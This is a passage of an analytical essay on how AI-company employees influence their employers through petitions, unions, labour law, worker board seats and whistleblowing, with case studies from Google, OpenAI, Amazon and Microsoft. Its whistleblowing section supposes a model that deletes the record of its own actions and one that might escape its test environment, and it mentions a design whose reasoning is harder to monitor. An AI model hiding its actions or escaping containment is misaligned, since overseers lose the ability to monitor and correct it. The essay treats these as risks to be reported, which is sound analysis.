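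Turner left in June. Dean left in August, and Turner notes that nothing public links Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. There is no evidence that Dean threatened to resign beforehand, so the episode can't show whether such a threat would have worked. It does show that relying on stars is difficult in practice, because the people with the most leverage have to be willing to use it.

Turner also reports that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Reviewers can see before anyone signs a drone contract that it may involve weapons. But an agreement that covers any lawful purpose gives them no specific use to object to, and the government doesn't have to tell Google what it later does under the agreement.

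Several more people resigned after the deal. Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, reported in June that a director had left over the Pentagon contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who doubted that Google could oversee military uses, left in October, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. So did Liguori, who had worked on power grids, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced the contract by taking sick leave and holiday. Google is not known to have changed the agreement in response to any of these resignations.

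OpenAI's staff had a little more success. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned over the company's Pentagon agreement, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Other employees objected too, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought the published part of OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. It is hard to say how much of this the staff achieved, because OpenAI was also losing customers.

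### Campaigns with help from outside

Google's employees had much more outside help against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that The Intercept revealed in August 2018. Google had told only a few hundred people about it. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more information and a role in ethical reviews, and several hundred later publicly called on Google to cancel it. Amnesty International, members of Congress from both parties and Vice President Mike Pence also opposed the project. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly.

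Google's privacy staff may have done more to stop Dragonfly than either letter did. The project's developers had been studying what people searched for on a Chinese website that Google owned. The Intercept reported in December 2018 that the privacy team objected when it discovered this, and that Google then cut off the developers' access to the data, which effectively halted the project. Reviewing the use of such data was already the privacy team's job, so it didn't need thousands of signatures.

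The largest protest at Google was about how it treated its employees. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, who created the Android operating system, $90 million when he left, after it had found an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. On 1 November about 20,000 employees walked out. Their demands included an end to forced arbitration, which sends workers' claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a seat for an employee on the board.

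A week later Google ended forced arbitration for claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 it announced the same change for all disputes between employees and the company. It did not give employees a board seat. Two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliation. Google denied this, and both women left in 2019.

The newspaper report prompted the walkout, but Google made its first concession so soon after the walkout that the staff probably deserve most of the credit. Investors and legislators helped to make the concession last. In 2020 Google's parent company settled shareholders' lawsuits over its handling of sexual misconduct and agreed to keep the limits on arbitration. In 2022 Congress gave workers throughout the United States the right to take claims of sexual harassment and assault to court, a right that a new chief executive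 at Google couldn't take away.

Amazon's employees waited longer for their company to act. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Amazon was selling its facial recognition system, Rekognition, to the police. Employees asked Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, to stop the sales in a letter that, according to one of them, 450 people signed. Sales continued, and at the 2019 annual meeting shareholders overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to restrict them.

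In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its facial recognition system. A police officer had killed George Floyd two weeks earlier, protests had spread across the country, and IBM had just left the facial recognition business. Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. Its staff had written a letter asking for much the same thing in 2018, without success, so the letter can't have been enough by itself. It may still have made the decision easier by giving Amazon's managers an early account of the objections.

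### Two campaigns over Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth roughly $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest the contract. Google fired about 28 people that week, and the workers' campaign group later put the total at about 50. Google said the fired workers had disrupted the workplace and made colleagues feel unsafe, but some of them said they had never entered the occupied offices, according to HR NEWS.

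In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter opposing contracts with armed forces. The letter avoided taking sides in any particular conflict. Three months later, some employees told TIME that they had received no meaningful response, according to البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024).

Google may have been unable to give the protesters what they wanted without breaking the contract. The Intercept reported that special terms of service applied to Nimbus instead of Google's usual ones. A later investigation found that Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products. Before the bid, a Google lawyer had warned that the company would have to accept terms favourable to the government. The protesters also lacked proof of a specific abuse. TIME reported in 2024 that there was no evidence that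 Google's cloud technology was helping to choose targets, though this is less reassuring because Google has a limited view of such work.

Microsoft partly gave way to a similar campaign. Employees had protested for more than a year against its work for the Israeli military, and the company had fired several of them after disruptions. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

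Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and he thanked the Guardian for its reporting. The timing supports crediting the newspaper, since Microsoft held out through more than a year of protest and then acted within two months of the Guardian's evidence. Smith also had good reason not to credit the protesters, because doing so would have encouraged more protests. Some investors, too, were asking for a review of how the company checked whether its customers were abusing human rights.

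Microsoft's decision was narrow and left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. As with Maven, the staff and their allies stopped one supplier, but the activity may have continued.

### Letters that cross company lines

In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI tried to keep the Pentagon from playing their companies off against each other. Their joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies' leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. By early March nearly 900 people had signed, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI.

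According to the letter, each company would give in if it feared the other was about to, as in the assurance game. Staff who made the same demand at both companies could ease that fear a little, but they couldn't commit their employers to anything, and they hadn't said publicly that they would all stop work. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within days, and Google followed in April.

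In July, staff at several AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a coordinated slowdown. This demand was easier for their leaders to accept because no company would have to slow down first. Amodei gave his September essay nearly the same title, but the rivals who welcomed the essay accepted no binding limit on speed in the following weeks.

The letter probably helped make it respectable for chief executives to discuss a slowdown. But its effect can't be measured separately, because the Hugging Face breach that month and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a similar influence.

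These two letters asked for different kinds of restraint. A company that refused the Pentagon risked losing a customer and perhaps being blacklisted, while one that endorsed coordinated pacing gave up nothing until its rivals agreed to terms. A chief executive's agreement with staff is therefore weak evidence that a campaign has succeeded, unless the company also gives something up.

### How often do campaigns succeed?

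Famous cases are a poor guide to how often employee campaigns succeed. Suppose employees run 100 campaigns and ten succeed. If journalists cover eight of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures, readers will hear of 26 campaigns and think that 31% succeed, rather than 10%. Campaigners also have good reason to retell victories, which help them recruit, while people who lost or were fired may prefer to move on.

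Some successes also go unreported. A manager may drop a bad idea after two engineers object in a meeting, and nobody outside the company will hear about it. Google's decision on the drone contract could easily have stayed private. Public campaigns may therefore fail more often than their reputation suggests, and employees may have more influence overall than the public record shows.

Collective Actions in Tech, a public archive started by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, is the best attempt at a broad record. It collects publicly documented protests, from open letters to strikes, in which more than one technology worker took part. The archive codes each protest by details such as date, company, place, kind of worker, form of action and issue, so readers can see which workers protest and about what. It covers warehouse workers and drivers, who get less attention than Google's engineers.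 But the archive doesn't code the results of protests, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. To do that, a researcher would have to judge whether the company in each entry changed course, and whether it would have done so anyway.

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use past worker activism to develop a theory. They divide the handling of a harm into three steps: somebody identifies it, somebody with authority decides whether it matters, and the organisation responds. Workers claim a say in this process on the grounds that they are subject to the technology themselves, help to make it, or know the system closely enough to see what others miss.

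Google's classified agreement weakens the claim based on employees' knowledge. An engineer may understand Gemini very well without knowing what the military is doing with it, so the process can fail at its first step. The theory helps explain why the employees objected to all classified work instead of asking Google to watch for particular abuses. It wasn't designed to predict which protests will succeed.

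In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum survey what managers, workers, investors, rival companies, journalists, non-profit groups and governments can each do to improve a company's conduct. Their cases include Maven and the sale of facial recognition to the police. They conclude that these groups can do most when they work together, which fits what happened with Dragonfly and Rekognition. But they chose the cases to illustrate what is possible, so the paper doesn't show how often such alliances fail.

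*Unlikely Organizers* (2025), by Tan, Luka and Mazo, is about the rise of labour activism among technology workers. This rise is a separate outcome from changes to a company's products, although the two can be connected. A campaign that loses may still leave employees who know and trust each other and are better prepared for the next one.

### What goes with success, and what makes it last

The table compares the main cases. It involves some judgement, particularly about what each concession cost the company.

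| Campaign | Did the company give way? | Pressure from others | Cost of giving way | What kept the result in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Mostly | The press and academics | Low at first, perhaps high later | Google's own principles, until 2025 |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | Yes | Congress, campaigners and the press | Possibly high | Probably political opposition |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Partly | The press, then investors and Congress | Low | A legal settlement and a federal law |
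| Rekognition, 2018–2020 | After two years | National protests and a rival's exit | Fairly low | Amazon's own policy |
| Nimbus, from 2021 | No | Campaigners and the press | High | No concession |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Partly | A press investigation and some investors | Fairly low | Microsoft's terms of service |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | No | The government pushed the other way | High | No concession |

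Companies gave way most readily when they had little to lose. Dragonfly is the main exception, since China could have been a huge market, but Google faced opposition in Congress and had no guarantee that the Chinese government would let it launch. The size of a protest seems to matter less. A protest by twenty thousand people failed to get an employee onto Google's board, but a privacy team could halt a project by cutting off its data.

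Specific evidence also helped at Microsoft, which could check a report about one unit's recordings against an existing rule. In 2026, Google employees objected to things the military might do in secret, and the company would have signed away its veto before anyone could prove an abuse. Staff who worry about a future AI disaster have the same problem, so they may do better to base their demands on something observable, such as a failed safety test or whether an evaluator has access.

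Whether a concession to employees lasts seems to depend on whether managers can undo it by themselves. Google could delete its pledge on weapons once the market and the government had changed, but it can't repeal an act of Congress. Even a lasting promise by one company does little to reduce the underlying harm if a rival takes over the work. To prevent that, staff need similar commitments from rivals or a law that covers all the companies.

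These patterns are tentative because they rest on only seven cases, all chosen because they were well known. They also come mostly from disputes about customers and working conditions. No staff campaign is yet known to have stopped a frontier company from training or releasing a particular model. Stopping would usually require the company to give up far more than the $9 million contract that Google let expire.

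DeepMind employees had already begun to look for stronger measures than a letter. In April 2026 its British staff voted to unionise, partly because of the coming Pentagon deal, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Liguori, who helped organise protests for a year before she resigned, came to think that petitions weren't enough and said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

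## Unions and the right to act together

Unlike a petition, a union can organise a strike. It also has officers, dues and a list of members, so it can raise the same demand again next year, after the news coverage has ended. People who sign a letter have no further obligations to each other, so a company can often wait for them to lose interest or leave. If a union wins recognition, the employer must negotiate with it as the representative of a defined group of workers. The law also restricts when an employer can dismiss people for joining a union or going on strike.

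Few technology workers have a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official American figures showing that 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs are unionised, compared with 10% of workers elsewhere. Legislators also wrote most labour law with pay and working hours in mind, but many AI staff want a say over what their company builds and who uses it.

### What American law protects

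The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most employees of private companies the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this concerted activity. It normally takes at least two workers, though one person can qualify by speaking for colleagues or trying to rally them. The purpose must also relate to the workers' interests as employees.

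The leading case is *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). On a bitterly cold day in 1959, seven men who had no union walked out of a Baltimore machine shop because its furnace had broken, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ordered the company to take them back with lost pay. The Supreme Court agreed, holding that the men didn't have to make a formal demand first and that their rights didn't depend on whether walking out was wise.

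In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a Texas paper company that had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter on its property. The newsletter criticised President Nixon's veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed an anti-union measure in the state constitution. The Court reasoned that workers often improve their conditions by appealing to legislators. But it warned that some causes are too remotely connected to employment to be protected, and it didn't decide whether workers could also strike for a political cause. AI researchers who together asked Congress to ban retaliation against staff who report dangers would be in a similar position to the *Eastex* workers, but a request for a treaty on superintelligence would have a much weaker connection to their employment.

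Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. The Board generally doesn't protect partial strikes, in which employees refuse the tasks they object to but keep doing the rest of their work and drawing their salary. Researchers who refused to work on one dangerous training run but carried on with everything else might therefore have less protection than if they had stopped all work and lost their pay. Even in an ordinary strike over pay, the employer may hire permanent replacements, and the strikers then have to wait for suitable jobs to open.

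A company that breaks the Act risks fairly little. The Board can order it to reinstate people and make up their lost pay, but can't fine it. The Board also deducts whatever they earned elsewhere in the meantime, so a researcher who joined a rival within a month might get almost nothing.

The Board also needs three members to decide cases. It had too few for most of 2025, after President Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January. The Senate restored the quorum in December by confirming two new members. Another member, David Prouty, had a term due to end in August 2026, which would leave the Board without a quorum again unless the Senate confirmed somebody else. Without a quorum, the Board's regional offices can still investigate complaints and run elections, but a company can delay a case by appealing to the Board, which cannot rule on it.

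### Supervisors and managers

The Act doesn't protect supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgment, on the employer's behalf, to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other workers, or to effectively recommend such decisions. Any one of these powers is enough. A senior researcher who suggests experiments to colleagues probably isn't a supervisor, but one who leads a team and decides its promotions probably is. If so, the company could lawfully fire them for joining a strike.

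The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, meaning people who form and carry out their employer's policies. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) it ruled that a university didn't have to bargain with its professors, because they largely decided what it taught, how it graded and whom it admitted.

Under that ruling, if an AI company's safety researchers won a binding vote on whether to release each model, the company could argue that they make its policy and are therefore managers with no right to bargain. A team that only gives advice has a safer legal position but less power over the decision.

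### What an American employer has to discuss

Concerted activity can protect workers from punishment, but it doesn't oblige a company to negotiate with them. For that, a union usually has to show that 30% of a suitable group of workers want an election, then win a majority of the votes cast. The company must then bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", although it never has to agree. The union can raise other subjects, but the company can refuse to discuss them.

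*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) limited employers' duty to bargain with unions. The company cleaned a nursing home in Brooklyn, gave up the contract in a dispute over its fee, and dismissed its 35 workers there. It refused to discuss the decision with the union they had recently elected. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain about the effects of leaving, such as severance pay, but not about whether to leave. The Court thought unions had even less claim to bargain over choices such as "product type and design", which affect employment only indirectly. An AI company would argue that whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, is such a choice.

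Staff can therefore improve their chances by how they frame a demand. The table is a prediction from the older cases, not settled law.

| Demand | A version the company probably has to discuss | A version it can probably refuse to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | No discipline for reporting a danger, with an outside arbitrator to settle disputes | Publication of all internal safety reports |
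| Safety staffing | Enough testers to finish their checks in normal working hours | A fifth of all computing power for safety research |
| Military work | A transfer to other work, without loss of pay, for anyone who objects | An end to the contract |

Whistleblower protection is the easiest of these to bargain over, because union contracts ordinarily cover discipline. Many already let an arbitrator decide whether an employer had a good enough reason to fire someone.

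Nurses have shown that staffing demands can also protect the public. In January 2023 about 7,000 nurses struck for three days at two New York hospital systems and won staffing standards that an arbitrator could enforce. Understaffing leaves nurses exhausted as well as patients neglected, so the nurses could bargain over it as part of their own workload. Safety testers who get four days to do a month's work could make the same argument. They would find it harder to argue that the company must hire more people for long-term research, since that has little to do with current employees' working conditions.

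A union that struck to end a military contract would also risk having to pay damages for an illegal secondary boycott, which means putting pressure on businesses that aren't part of the union's dispute. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union, to protest its invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in *ILA v. Allied International* (1982) that this was an illegal secondary boycott. A company could argue that engineers who strike over a Pentagon contract are really in a dispute with the Pentagon. The engineers would reply that they object to their own employer's decision, and they might win.

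### Britain's shorter list of subjects

British law makes it easier for a union to win recognition but requires the employer to discuss less. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that most employers recognise unions voluntarily, knowing that the union could otherwise seek an order. The compulsory route works roughly like this:

1. The union asks the employer for recognition. If the employer refuses and talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent state body.
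2. The union proves that at least 10% of the proposed group are members, and that no other independent union already represents any of them.
3. The committee decides whether the group is a sensible one for the employer to bargain with, and can redraw it.
4. The committee decides whether to grant recognition, usually after a ballot if most of the group aren't members.

The government made this route easier on 6 April 2026. Unions no longer have to show at the start that most of the group are likely to support them, and they need only a majority of the votes cast, according to the official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Previously, at least 40% of the whole group also had to vote in favour. In a group of 1,200 people, a union therefore needed at least 480 votes, even if hardly anyone opposed it. If 500 of them vote now, 251 votes are enough.

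But under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, a union that wins this way can insist on bargaining about "pay, hours and holidays" but not about other subjects, unless the employer agrees to add them. Judges don't always read those words narrowly. Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) describes how the Court of Appeal sided with a pilots' union that wanted to negotiate over rosters, which the airline had mostly refused to do. But rosters determine when a pilot works, and extending the words to cover a company's choice of customers would be a much bigger stretch.

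A voluntary agreement can go much further. Lewis Silkin's list of possible subjects includes discipline and the allocation of work, which could cover a right to refuse military projects. British unions usually can't enforce these agreements in court, since most are binding "in honour only". But some terms can become part of each employee's contract, and the employee can then sue over them. A right to refuse certain work would protect an AI researcher much more as a contract term than as a company principle.

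Recognition also gives a union rights beyond the annual pay round. The employer must give the union the information it needs for bargaining, give its officials paid time off, and consult it about large redundancies and, if asked, about health and safety. These rights could matter to researchers who expect AI to take over their jobs.

British workers can strike without recognition if their union holds a proper ballot, but the law protects the strike only if it is part of a trade dispute. *Part V Industrial action* of the same Act requires a trade dispute to be "wholly or mainly" about matters such as conditions of employment or how work is shared out.

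In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting a football cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because it wasn't about the staff's terms of employment. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have won if it had asked for a clause in its members' employment contracts excusing them from such broadcasts. Another senior judge later doubted that a union could turn a political quarrel into a trade dispute just by drafting a clause, and Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a trade dispute. AI staff in Britain would still have a stronger legal case if they struck for a right to refuse military work than if they struck to make their employer end a military contract.

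### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) were trying to organise Google's British staff before the Pentagon deal. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records their application concerning Google UK, in November 2025. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* told employees that the unions had to prove majority support, a requirement the government removed the following April.

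Only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU took part in the widely reported union recognition vote of spring 2026. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% backed a request for recognition but does not say how many people voted, so 98% could mean 98 people or several hundred. The union dates the vote to May, while other accounts put it in April. Google stressed to Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize".

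According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the members wanted the Israeli and American militaries to stop using Google's AI, and Google to restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. DeepMind staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve important products such as Gemini. American staff who did this while taking their normal pay might have no legal protection, because it looks like a partial strike.

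In their formal letter, the unions asked for much less. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that they sought bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, the only subjects on which the law could force Google to bargain. The unions probably hoped to start with these and add other subjects later.

Google had ten working days to reply. On 19 May it refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, the state conciliation service. Google called this "a standard next step", according to LBC. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that Google's response opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. The unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee if the talks failed, and they did so in November.

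It isn't clear whether the committee has ordered a ballot. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would be voting "soon", but the committee must first accept the application and settle who belongs to the group, which can take a long time. The CWU applied for recognition at a single Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) went against the union more than a year later. Steinhorn puts the DeepMind group at 1,200 people, while most reports in May gave about 1,000 or "over 1,000". The group may have grown, or the reports may have counted different people. The committee's definition of the group will decide who can vote.

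A large majority among union members is a poor guide to how everyone else will vote. At Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, another union also reached a ballot of British staff in November 2026. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that turnout was 93.2% and three-quarters of voters opposed recognition. DeepMind's researchers have different complaints and are harder to replace, so they may vote differently. But the organisers told Steinhorn they hoped for a turnout of just over half, and people who ignored the campaign may be less enthusiastic than those who joined it.

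Two union supporters told Steinhorn anonymously that DeepMind's management had been "timid" in opposing them. They said managers first called unions undemocratic and now argue that bargaining can cover only holiday pay and hours. If the union wins recognition through the committee, the managers will be mostly right about that. The union would have to persuade Google to bargain over a right of moral refusal, and the company's fear of losing researchers may help more than anything in the statute.

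Google has been more accommodating elsewhere in Britain. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that another union, Prospect, may now speak to Google's employees across the country about joining. According to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, the agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, and Google said it had signed to comply with the new employment law. Google still has no duty to bargain with Prospect.

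### A pact between staff at rival companies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed in November 2026 that AI employees organise without seeking union recognition. He reasoned that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, a company would negotiate even if the law did not require it to. The group could demand, for example, that the company admit independent evaluators by a set date or disclose how much computing power it gives to safety research. It could also warn others if the company broke a promise, which would make the company's promises more believable.

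His boldest idea is a conditional pact between employees of different companies. In his example, OpenAI orders its researchers to adopt a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Sam Altman says that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If Anthropic's staff say yes, both groups can refuse to build it, and neither company has to fear that the other will build one first.

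In the worked example, such a pact would change both companies' choices. Suppose each starts with an h of 1, so it releases regardless of what its rival does. A walkout would lower either company's payoff by 4, and their leaders think one is 60% likely. That raises h to 3.4, and each company will wait if it is more than 30% confident that the other will. If the leaders thought a walkout was more than 75% likely, h would rise above 4 and each company would wait even if its rival didn't.

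Alexander is right that American workers have some legal protection even without a recognised union, as the men in Baltimore showed. He also makes the good suggestion that researchers could start by bargaining over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Because it threatens their own jobs, they have an ordinary workplace interest in a subject that also matters to everybody else.

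His legal argument has other weaknesses. He suggests that two employees with a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough for legal protection, but they must also be pursuing their interests as employees, and neither can be a supervisor or manager. Many of the dozen researchers a company most needs probably lead teams, so the law may not protect them. If OpenAI's staff refused to work on the looped transformer but kept doing their other work, the company could call it a partial strike. Alexander accepts that staff may lose their protection when they act on issues unrelated to their work, but he thinks no company would dare to fire dozens of leading researchers. He may be right about them, but a company could more easily fire a few less famous colleagues as a warning to others.

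He also suggests that employees who trust their company should organise to give it more options. Their group would have to be independent of the company, because American law forbids employers to dominate or finance a labour organisation. A friendly "research council" that OpenAI set up and paid for could be illegal if it negotiated over working conditions.

The pact itself would be the riskiest part. American law largely exempts unions from the competition rules that bind companies, but a union can lose the exemption by joining forces with employers. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), electrical workers in New York had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the union was not immune when it helped businesses restrain trade. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their staff to make a deal that the companies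 couldn't lawfully make themselves, a court could reach the same conclusion.

Alexander concedes that his example may be borderline legal, but he would still welcome it because he expects any court case to be slow and any penalty weak. That is optimistic, since courts can award triple damages in competition cases. The risk of such damages might not worry a group of employees with little money, but it would worry the companies.

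The staff would also have to find out whether the other side was keeping the deal. An OpenAI researcher who told a friend at Anthropic about a secret new design could be revealing a trade secret, and OpenAI has already fired people this year for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A safer pact would set its conditions in advance and check them against facts that each company already publishes, or let an embedded evaluator confirm whether they had been met. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design, but he hopes a deal between two groups of staff would give governments something to copy.

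A pact also depends on what most employees want. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back their chief executive. Employees who own shares would also lose money in a long strike.

### The Alphabet Workers Union

Google already has an organisation somewhat like the one Alexander describes. Just over 200 employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, with support from the Communications Workers of America. The new union didn't seek a company-wide election, so Google has no duty to bargain with it. Its members pay dues, support colleagues in disputes and can invoke the ordinary right to act together. Both Google's own staff and contractors can join.

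The union has lasted much longer than most protests and can still mobilise people. Večernji list's *Tisuće Googleovih radnika traže zaštitu od otkaza zbog procvata umjetne inteligencije* reports that more than 4,500 employees signed the union's petition about layoffs in July 2026. That is over four times as many as signed the spring letter against classified work for the Pentagon. The petition asked for guaranteed severance pay, a chance to leave voluntarily before Google forced anyone out, and an end to performance ratings that the employees believe follow quotas. Layoffs threaten far more people directly, and the union had years to build the network that circulated the petition. A movement that began with job security could recruit many people who would never sign a letter about superintelligence, though they might not support a strike over superintelligence later.

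Some of the union's members did seek a formal vote, and in 2023 a group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41 to 0 for the union. Google refused to bargain, arguing that another company, Cognizant, employed them. The contract ended in February 2024 and the team lost its jobs. Google's own researchers would be much harder to dismiss, but the case shows that even a unanimous vote can achieve little while an employer contests its duty to bargain.

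### Workers on the board

The Google employees who walked out in 2018 asked for an employee seat on the board, a stronger measure than bargaining. Germany has required this for decades. Employees there generally fill a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees managers, in companies with more than 500 workers, and half in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, shareholders can still outvote employees because the chair, whom shareholders choose, can break a tie.

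*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares German companies founded shortly before and shortly after a change in the law in August 1994. Germany abolished the one-third rule for smaller stock corporations founded after that date but kept it for existing ones. Simply comparing companies that have worker directors with those that don't would be misleading, because they also differ in size and age.

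Jäger and his colleagues found that companies with worker directors had more capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less. Many economists had expected worker directors to discourage investment by demanding a larger share of the profits. Companies with worker directors also didn't pay noticeably higher wages for comparable workers, and their profits weren't clearly different.

Jäger and Schoefer also studied Finland with Jarkko Harju, in *Voice at Work*. From 1991, Finnish companies with at least 150 employees had to give workers representation on a board or advisory council if the workers wanted it. Productivity rose slightly, but workers were no less likely to quit. This counts against Hirschman's idea that people who have a voice have less need to leave, although the Finnish representatives had limited power.

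These studies make it harder for an AI company to claim that a worker director would ruin it. They don't measure whether worker directors stop dangerous products, and the finding on investment could even be a reason to doubt that they do. Worker directors at an AI company might vote for more data centres and faster growth, especially if their colleagues owned shares. They would probably learn about failed safety tests earlier than other employees, but directors usually have to keep a company's secrets, so they couldn't simply warn everyone else.

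Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board throughout the years it was fitting diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. There is no public evidence that they knew. An employee director at an AI company might not know that a model was dangerous unless managers had to report its test results to the board.

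## Whistleblowing and the laws that protect it

Like a worker director, a tester whose manager ignores a failed safety test usually has to keep the result secret. Whistleblowing laws are supposed to give such people somewhere to report the information and to stop the company from punishing them for doing so.

These laws can also strengthen other kinds of restraint. An agreement between companies to wait can work with a much smaller penalty if most breaches come to light, and employees are most likely to know about a breach. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, make a similar argument about international AI agreements, which countries may break if they don't expect anyone to find out.

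### From first doubt to outcome

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a new model sometimes deletes the record of its own actions. Her manager says the team has fixed the problem, but she can still reproduce it, and the release is three weeks away.

The tester first has to decide whether she is right, since another team may have added a safeguard she doesn't know about. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 67% of them made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That was often soon enough to matter, because continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, but the tester has only three weeks.

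Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to an outsider. The tester's own company is probably the best place for her to start, since a senior manager could postpone the release the same afternoon. But the company also learns from an internal report who is unhappy. If nothing happens, she can go to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, who will have to check her account without her access to the model. European rules give an authority three months, or six with good reason, to tell a whistleblower what it has done about a report, and the company can release the model in the meantime.

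Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation. They give ranges because some of the records were incomplete. Employers unfairly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and helped the careers of at least 17%. All 30 came from lists of famous cases and had eventually reported successfully, so the study leaves out people whose warnings had no effect.

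A fired whistleblower may later win compensation or her old job, but neither does anything about the model she warned about. By the time a court rules, the company may have released several more. A law that only compensates whistleblowers well is therefore of limited use for AI. Getting a warning quickly to someone who can act on it matters at least as much as compensation.

### Dangers that break no law

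Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. This works reasonably well for fraud, which is always illegal, but badly for frontier AI, because a company can release a very dangerous model without breaking any law.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government, before the breach of Hugging Face, that a model might escape from its test environment. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegality.

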